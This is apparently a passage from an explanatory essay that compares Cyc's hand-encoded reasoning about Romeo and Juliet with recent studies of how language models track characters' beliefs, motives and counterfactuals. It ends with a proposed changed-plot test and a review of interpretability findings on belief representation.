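Cyc can also weigh arguments for and against an answer about the play. For example, Lenat asks whether Romeo believes that Juliet is dead after Balthasar tells him so. The argument for yes is that Balthasar is a loyal servant who saw her in the vault. The argument for no is that Romeo has had no word from the friar, and he asks Balthasar whether there are letters. The eyewitness report is the stronger argument, so the answer is yes. Cycorp explains that when Cyc cannot rank strong arguments on both sides, it accepts neither the statement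 nor its opposite.

In principle, Cyc could fall back on a general theorem prover, a program that could work on anything written in CycL. In a footnote to Lenat and Marcus's 2023 paper, Lenat wrote that over a million queries in a row had reached this prover and timed out. Cycorp had "quietly turned the general theorem prover off" about a decade before the paper, and he wrote that the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Lenat's 2019 slides still listed a "General Theorem Prover" as part of Cyc.

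Switching off a program that never finishes is sensible, but it leaves Cyc able to express many questions that it cannot answer. Cycorp's *Technology Overview* says that if a person would draw a conclusion from some English sentences, Cyc will draw it from their CycL versions. That is true only where the specialised reasoners can find the steps to the conclusion, and the four that Lenat and Marcus described deal with chains of relations, equations and chemistry, not beliefs. Whether Cyc can handle nested beliefs therefore has to be judged from what it has done.

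### The demonstration and Marcus's objection

The best evidence is the demonstration in Lenat's Romeo essay, which Marcus (2020) described in *The Next Decade in AI*. The demonstration started from a synopsis of the plot, a list of moments in the story, and statements about what the characters did, knew, intended and expected at each moment. Cyc also had common-sense rules, such as that a certain poison kills at once and that a dead person no longer has to marry anyone. It used all of these to derive a complex conclusion about the plot.

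Marcus thought Cyc's inference was "on a completely different level" from anything neural networks had produced, both in its sophistication and in how easy it was to follow. He called Cyc an existence proof that a program can reason subtly about people if it has enough abstract knowledge and a rich enough logic.

Marcus's main objection was that Cyc had not read the play, or even the synopsis. Cycorp's engineers had translated the story into logic by hand. This is a serious weakness, because anyone who writes down that Romeo does not know about the potion at a certain moment has already understood the most important fact in the plot. The engineers also choose which facts to enter, so Cyc does not have to work out which ones matter. Marcus thought the system "fine for demonstration purposes", but said that a useful one would have to build its list of moments and beliefs from the text. He also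 suspected that Cyc was brittle and depended on exactly how people had translated a situation.

A stronger test would have changed the plot. For example, if the letter reaches Romeo, he should no longer believe Balthasar and would have no reason to buy poison. If Cyc had got a series of such variations right, with nobody adjusting the rules in between, its conclusions would clearly have come from its general knowledge and not from the engineers' choices. Marcus reported one worked example, which shows that Cyc could reach such a conclusion but not how often it would.

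### Cyc's track record

Other sources offer little public evidence of whether Cyc can answer such questions. In *Evaluating CYC* (2016), the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the number of published examples "astonishingly small". Most only combined a hierarchy of types with restrictions on what sort of thing a word can apply to. Davis, who has written with Marcus on common sense, reported that AI researchers generally regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure" and that few people outside Cycorp used it.

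Davis also explained why Cyc is hard to test. It has no single task, such as translation, on which an outsider can score it. Nearly all its statements are probably true, so checking their accuracy would reveal little. How much common sense Cyc lacks matters more, but nobody has a complete list to compare it with. Cyc must also avoid being misled by the wrong rules, which is harder to demonstrate than having the right ones. Davis asked Cycorp to publish worked examples with variations and to choose a public task at which Cyc could excel, such as ruling out impossible translations.

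Something like the account he wanted was under way when Lenat died. Marcus wrote in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that he and Lenat had drafted nearly 40,000 words on what Cyc had taught Lenat, including the reasons for its failures. They never finished the draft.

Cycorp defends Cyc by pointing to its paying customers. Its *Technology Overview* lists customers including an oil company, an investment bank, hospitals and the US Department of Defense, and claims that Cyc gave the oil company fewer false alarms and fewer missed problems. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a possible case of insider dealing that Cyc had detected. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc inferred that they knew each other. This is a good use of common sense, but it takes only one easy step and is much simpler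 than reasoning about what Juliet believes Romeo believes. Davis accepted that customers who had paid for 30 years must be reasonably satisfied, but thought this hard to interpret without knowing what they used Cyc for.

Yuxi Liu gave the harshest verdict in *Cyc* (2025), a long history of the project presented as an obituary. Liu found no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence, and argued that its known commercial uses relied on standard methods that other companies also offered. Lenat had expected Cyc to know enough by about 1995 to start learning mainly by reading, but it never reached that point. By that standard, Liu is right to call the project a failure. But outsiders still don't know how well Cyc reasons about a story that someone has already entered into it, because Cycorp's secrecy has kept them from testing this.

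Cyc's reputation has faded, but some researchers still share its aim. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), a group of them argued that the lack of large stores of common sense was holding back practical AI. They called for a new store and asked how far people would get with something simpler than Cyc.

### Whether language models can do the translating

A language model might translate the stories so that people don't have to do it by hand. Lenat and Marcus tried this with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. They asked it to translate into CycL a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain day. The result amazed Cycorp's staff at first glance, but it said that the date did the touching, left out "you", and gave several relations the wrong names or the wrong kinds of argument.

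Lenat and Marcus still thought that repairing such attempts might be easier for Cyc than starting from the English. They also suggested a way to train the model. Cyc could already turn CycL into passable English, so it could produce any number of English sentences with known CycL translations. The model would translate these sentences back into CycL, and Cyc would correct its mistakes.

By 2025 others had built working systems of this kind without Cyc. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, described chatbots in which a language model turns the user's input into logical statements. A reasoner named s(CASP) reasons from these statements, and the model turns the result back into English. Tudor and colleagues preferred s(CASP) to Cyc because it is open source and uses a few general mechanisms,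 whereas Cyc uses over a thousand reasoners. But their examples are modest. In one, the chatbot moves from discussing *Titanic* to *Catch Me If You Can* because Leonardo DiCaprio acts in both. This requires a rule about shared actors, but no reasoning about beliefs, nested or otherwise.

The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by Claude agents is far more impressive. Given that proof, GPT-3's confusion about the blue object is weak evidence of what current models can do. However, mathematicians state most of what a translator needs, while storytellers leave much of it for the reader to supply.

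A story also offers no check like Lean's. Cyc could catch the error about the date, because dates do not touch things. It would have more trouble if the model left out that Juliet believes this and wrote only that Romeo will believe she is alive until she wakes. That is a valid statement in CycL, and a program that has not yet reached Balthasar's report may even rate it as likely. To avoid the mistake, the model has to keep track of who believes what as it reads, which is the ability Lenat said such systems lacked.

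## Whether systems trained on text can follow beliefs, motives and causes in stories

A reader of *Romeo and Juliet* has to keep track of what each character believes and explain why Romeo, believing Juliet dead, buys poison. This takes what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want, and to predict their actions from it. A reader can also say what would have happened if the friar's letter had arrived, which is counterfactual reasoning. A language model may track beliefs well but be poor at predicting actions or imagining a different plot, so each ability needs separate evidence.

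### The early tests

Psychologists often test theory of mind in children with a false-belief task, such as the one that *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) describes. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The child must say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move it. A child who says "the box" is answering from their own knowledge. Sally's belief has to be false because, if Anne had left the marble alone, a child who ignored Sally's beliefs would still get the answer right.

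*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers gave such tasks to language models. Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know his hypothesis write forty new ones, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as a six-year-old. Tomer Ullman then tested an earlier model, GPT-3.5, on slightly changed versions of standard tasks. In one standard task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes it holds chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original task but failed changed versions like this one.

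In 2023 Lenat and Marcus reported that ChatGPT gave contradictory answers about *Romeo and Juliet*. Its first answer was that Romeo commits suicide at the end, but when they then asked whether he dies during the play, it answered that there was no way to know. It also gave a wrong answer when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. These mistakes illustrate brittleness well, but they are single exchanges with a model that OpenAI replaced long ago.

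### Beliefs about beliefs

Lenat and Marcus thought people could reason well, and almost effortlessly, about even deeply nested beliefs and wishes. Their example began "Ukraine hopes that the U.S. believes that Putin plans to". Counting the levels, as researchers often do, can be a misleading way to measure how hard such questions are. Suppose someone asks where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four saw the cake go into the fridge, and saw each other watching, the answer is the fridge, and a reader can find it without tracking the four beliefs separately.

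The cake example comes from *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which counts a question as truly four-level only if a different event settles each step of the chain. Only 2.5 per cent of the four-level questions in an older test, Hi-ToM, met this standard. In 85 per cent of Hi-ToM's four-level questions, the right answer was also the answer to a simpler question or the place where the object really was.

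The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that did meet the standard, based on 100 invented situations involving lies, secret observers and people who arrive late. They tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the models answered directly, they averaged 73.5 per cent at one level, 44.6 per cent at two and 20.0 per cent at four. When they could reason at length first, the four-level average rose to 60.5 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

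Lenat's question about what Juliet believes Romeo will believe has two levels. The four models averaged 62 per cent on two-level questions about prose stories when prompted to think step by step, so these questions were clearly not easy for them. They would probably do better with the longer reasoning that brought them to 60.5 per cent on four-level questions.

People found the questions hard too. In a small pilot, they got 33.3 per cent right overall and 6.7 per cent at four levels of nesting. This counts against the idea that people handle deep nesting almost effortlessly. It does not show that models are better than people, because the participants could not reread the stories while answering, whereas a model in effect can.

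You and colleagues looked more closely at two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, and found a pattern in their mistakes. On two-level questions, which ask what one person thinks another person believes, most of the models' errors gave the other person's actual belief. The same mistake about the play would be to answer that Juliet expects Romeo to think she is dead, because Romeo does come to think so.

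The researchers' remedy closely resembles Lenat's. The language model reads the story once and lists its events, with who saw each one and who knew that they had seen it. A short conventional program then works out the answer from the list. With reasoning switched on, this raised the four-level average from 60.5 to 83.2 per cent. It helped much less at two levels, where the average without extended reasoning rose from 62 to 67 per cent. On 90 questions, the program got every answer right from correct lists but only 73.1 per cent from lists the models had written. Most of the remaining difficulty was therefore in reading the story, which Cycorp's engineers had done for Cyc. The result supports pairing a language model with explicit reasoning, although the program needed only a few rules about who had seen what, rather than millions of common-sense rules.

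### From belief to action

A system can identify what a character believes and still fail to use that information. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once she has paid, whether that was reasonable.

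In a later version of the study, GPT-5 got 98.5 per cent of the questions about awareness right, but only 64.4 per cent of those about what the person would do and 40.0 per cent of those about whether the person's behaviour was reasonable. Guessing would score 50 per cent. GPT-5 therefore tended to judge people like Mary as if they knew what the reader knew. Another model, GPT-4o, predicted that a neighbour would back away from a woman's toolbox and call animal control because a venomous snake was hidden inside, although the neighbour had no way of knowing about the snake.

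In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when they tested models on 500 short stories based on human-written fiction. In one, Mark throws a stick for his dog. Out of his sight, the dog stops beside a person who is bleeding and barely conscious. A model asked what Mark will do next should answer that he will look for his dog, not that he will call an ambulance. Two people who each answered 50 questions got 92 per cent right. The best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, got 69 per cent and GPT-5.4 got 61 per cent. Setting GPT-5 to reason harder raised its score only from 57 to 58 per cent.

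The models may have answered wrongly because they were predicting the plot rather than Mark's next action. When a narrator mentions an injured person in the bushes, the hero usually finds them. Human readers know this convention too, but it rarely misled them. When the researchers told the models to attend to what the character knew, scores rose by 14.8 points on average and the best reached 85 per cent. Both companies have since released newer models, which may score higher.

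The effect of the hint suggests that the models have some of the ability but don't always use it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) examined this in three small open models. On the *SimpleToM* stories, Llama-3.1-8B recognised what people knew in 99.4 per cent of cases but predicted their behaviour correctly in only 28.9 per cent. Reminding it of the person's state of mind raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour to 63.2 per cent. But a worked example that improved these predictions lowered its accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent.

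The figures depend on the method. When Gu and colleagues ran the same model on the same stories, it scored 88.1 per cent on awareness, 38.5 per cent on behaviour and 54.6 per cent on reasonableness. Both teams still found a large gap between recognising what someone knows and predicting what they will do. This matters for Lenat's argument about safety because a system that needs a reminder will fail when nobody thinks to give one.

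### Motives and causes in long fiction

In a whole novel or film, the relevant facts may be hundreds of pages apart, and characters change their minds. *STAGE* (2026) tests models on 151 full screenplays in English and Chinese, with 5,010 questions that require evidence from several scenes. Some are about the cause of an event or a character's motive. GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, 62.5 per cent.

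Part of the difficulty was that a search program chose which scenes each model saw, and it sometimes missed relevant ones. But even when it found every relevant scene, 27 to 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. Questions about time were especially hard, with only 45 to 49 per cent correct. In another task, models had to update a description of a character's goals, knowledge and relationships as the film went on. GPT-5.5's errors were mostly omissions. It captured about three quarters of what was true of the character at each point, and less than 1 per cent of its claims about the character's current state contradicted the screenplay.

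*MultivationBench* (2026) found a similar problem with motives. Models often gave plausible reasons for a character's actions but missed others, and most did worse on the longest stories. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) reports another test in which none of seven leading models performed consistently on novels beyond 64,000 tokens, or roughly 48,000 words. *Romeo and Juliet* is about half that long, so its length alone should not cause a model to fail.

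*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) offers a clearer comparison with people. It tests how well people and models judge whether an invented past for a character is consistent with the book, using characters from 13 novels. For example, the human judges rejected a past in which Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, became an expert in toxicology by studying an Indian medical text, because he never shows such expertise. Readers who knew the books got 82 per cent right, and their reasoning was sound in 79 per cent of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, got 68.7 per cent right, but both its answer and its reasoning were correct in only 43 per cent of cases. Google has since replaced that model, but the gap between its answers and its reasoning shows why Lenat was right to follow each of his hard questions with "Why?"

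### What would have happened otherwise

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) explains that to answer a counterfactual question, a model has to identify what has changed and then reason consistently within the changed situation. For example, to answer what would have happened in *Romeo and Juliet* if the friar's letter had arrived, a model has to set aside the play's well-known ending.

The most recent broad test is about science, technology, history and society rather than stories. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100. Because such questions have no single right answer, half the score measured how many of the causal links in an answer its own text clearly supported, and the other half measured whether the answer kept to the changed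 premise and covered the main mechanisms. On causal links, GPT-5.5 scored 72.8 for science and technology but only 57.4 for history and society, where people's choices matter more. GPT-5.4 marked the answers, and it comes from the same company as the top-scoring model, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that all six models left gaps.

Studies of counterfactuals in stories are older or use small models, so they cannot show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) had models retell stories after changing an event. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, did not produce logical stories when given only a few examples. They improved when the researchers trained them with rewards for sound causal structure. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024),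 models relied heavily on the order in which events appeared in a story and on what they already knew about the world. Both tendencies would cause problems with a changed version of a famous play.

### Memorisation and a fairer test

Right answers about *Romeo and Juliet* are weak evidence that a model can follow the characters' motives, because the play and centuries of commentary on it are in the training data. A model could repeat a critic's explanation of why Romeo kills himself without working anything out. The play would fail the tests that *ANIMASK* (2026) used to avoid this problem. *ANIMASK* kept a story only if no model could recognise it from its opening, fill in a missing name, continue the exact text, predict the ending or identify the work from its title.

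Memorisation does not explain every good result. When *STAGE* changed the names in the screenplays, scores hardly moved, but when it removed the text, accuracy fell by 42 to 52 points. The models were therefore getting most of their answers from the text. In *PRELUDE*, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best without any text from the novels, and giving it relevant passages lowered its score from 68.7 to 63.3 per cent.

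A changed plot would test a language model better, as it would Cyc. Suppose Friar John reaches Mantua and gives Romeo the letter before Balthasar arrives. In one version, Romeo recognises Friar Laurence's handwriting and believes the letter. In the other, Friar Laurence has hurt his hand and dictated it. Romeo does not recognise the writing, decides that the Capulets have forged the letter to lure him back to Verona, and burns it. In both versions, Balthasar then tells him that Juliet is dead, and Friar John goes home and reports that he delivered the letter. The right answers are as follows:

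| Question | Shakespeare's plot | Romeo believes the letter | Romeo thinks it forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Balthasar's news, does Romeo believe Juliet is dead? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does he buy poison to die beside her? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does Friar Laurence think Romeo is following the plan? | No | Yes, rightly | Yes, wrongly |
| If the letter had been in handwriting Romeo trusted, would he have acted differently? | No, it never arrived | No, he trusted it already | Yes |

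A model that relied on memory would answer that Romeo buys poison in every version. One that followed events but not beliefs might answer that Romeo knows the truth and lives, because the letter has arrived. Each would get one of the changed versions right by luck, so the test needs both versions. The question about Friar Laurence is especially useful because, in the forged-letter version, his belief about Romeo is false and differs from his belief in Shakespeare's plot.

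The explanations would matter as much as the answers. If a model correctly predicted that Romeo buys poison in the forged-letter version, but said he does so because the letter never reached him, the explanation would count against it. A model might instead point out that Balthasar's news fits what the letter said, so Romeo could begin to wonder whether the letter was genuine. That would count in the model's favour, because the point follows from the changed plot and not from the original.

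The test would need dozens of such plots, with new names and different misunderstandings, and human readers would have to answer the same questions. Programs could help write the plots. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) describes a method that lists the facts a story establishes in its first act, makes one of them false, and works out how the rest of the story would change. The researchers use this method to plant plot holes for models to find.

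### What right answers would show

Even if a model did well on many new plots, people would disagree about what this meant. *Better Think Thrice* takes a behavioural view, in which a model that notices the change and reasons correctly within it has internalised the causal structure, "at least behaviorally", however it got there. Ullman was more sceptical, and thought that whatever the models of 2023 were doing was probably not theory of mind. Someone might ask for more than correct answers because GPT-3.5 had looked competent until he changed the bag, and no set of tests can cover every possible change. Evidence that a model keeps a separate record of what each character believes would give some reason to expect it to cope with untested changes.

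In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that a model can follow characters' beliefs by doing more than matching words in a question with words in the story. They studied simple stories in which two characters each change the state of an object and may not see what the other does. They found that the model links each character to an object and its state by internal labels, then uses these labels to look back for the information when a question calls for it. If one character can see the other, a further step brings in what the other did.

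*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) adds that models use the same internal place for a fact and for a character's belief about it, while a separate mechanism selects which to report. Cyc, by contrast, keeps beliefs and facts in separate microtheories. In earlier work that the paper cites, researchers could read a character's belief from a model's internal activity and change the model's answers by altering that activity. In small models, *Mechanist* (2026) identified "belief heads", components that help keep a person's stated belief separate from what the model has learned about the world.

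These findings make it hard to argue that language models have no internal representation of belief. But they come from short stories about simple facts, such as where an object is, and often from small models. They do not show that a model represents why Romeo would rather die than live without Juliet.

You et al. hid paragraphs of a story from Gemma and Qwen to see which ones affected their answers. When the models answered a simpler question instead of the one asked, the paragraph that mattered most was usually the one that settled the simpler question. The models had used evidence about the wrong person's point of view.

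An internal record also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) reports that models can show internal signs of registering that a story is incoherent but still fail to identify the problem when asked. Such a record helps with the serious decisions that worried Lenat only if the model uses it.
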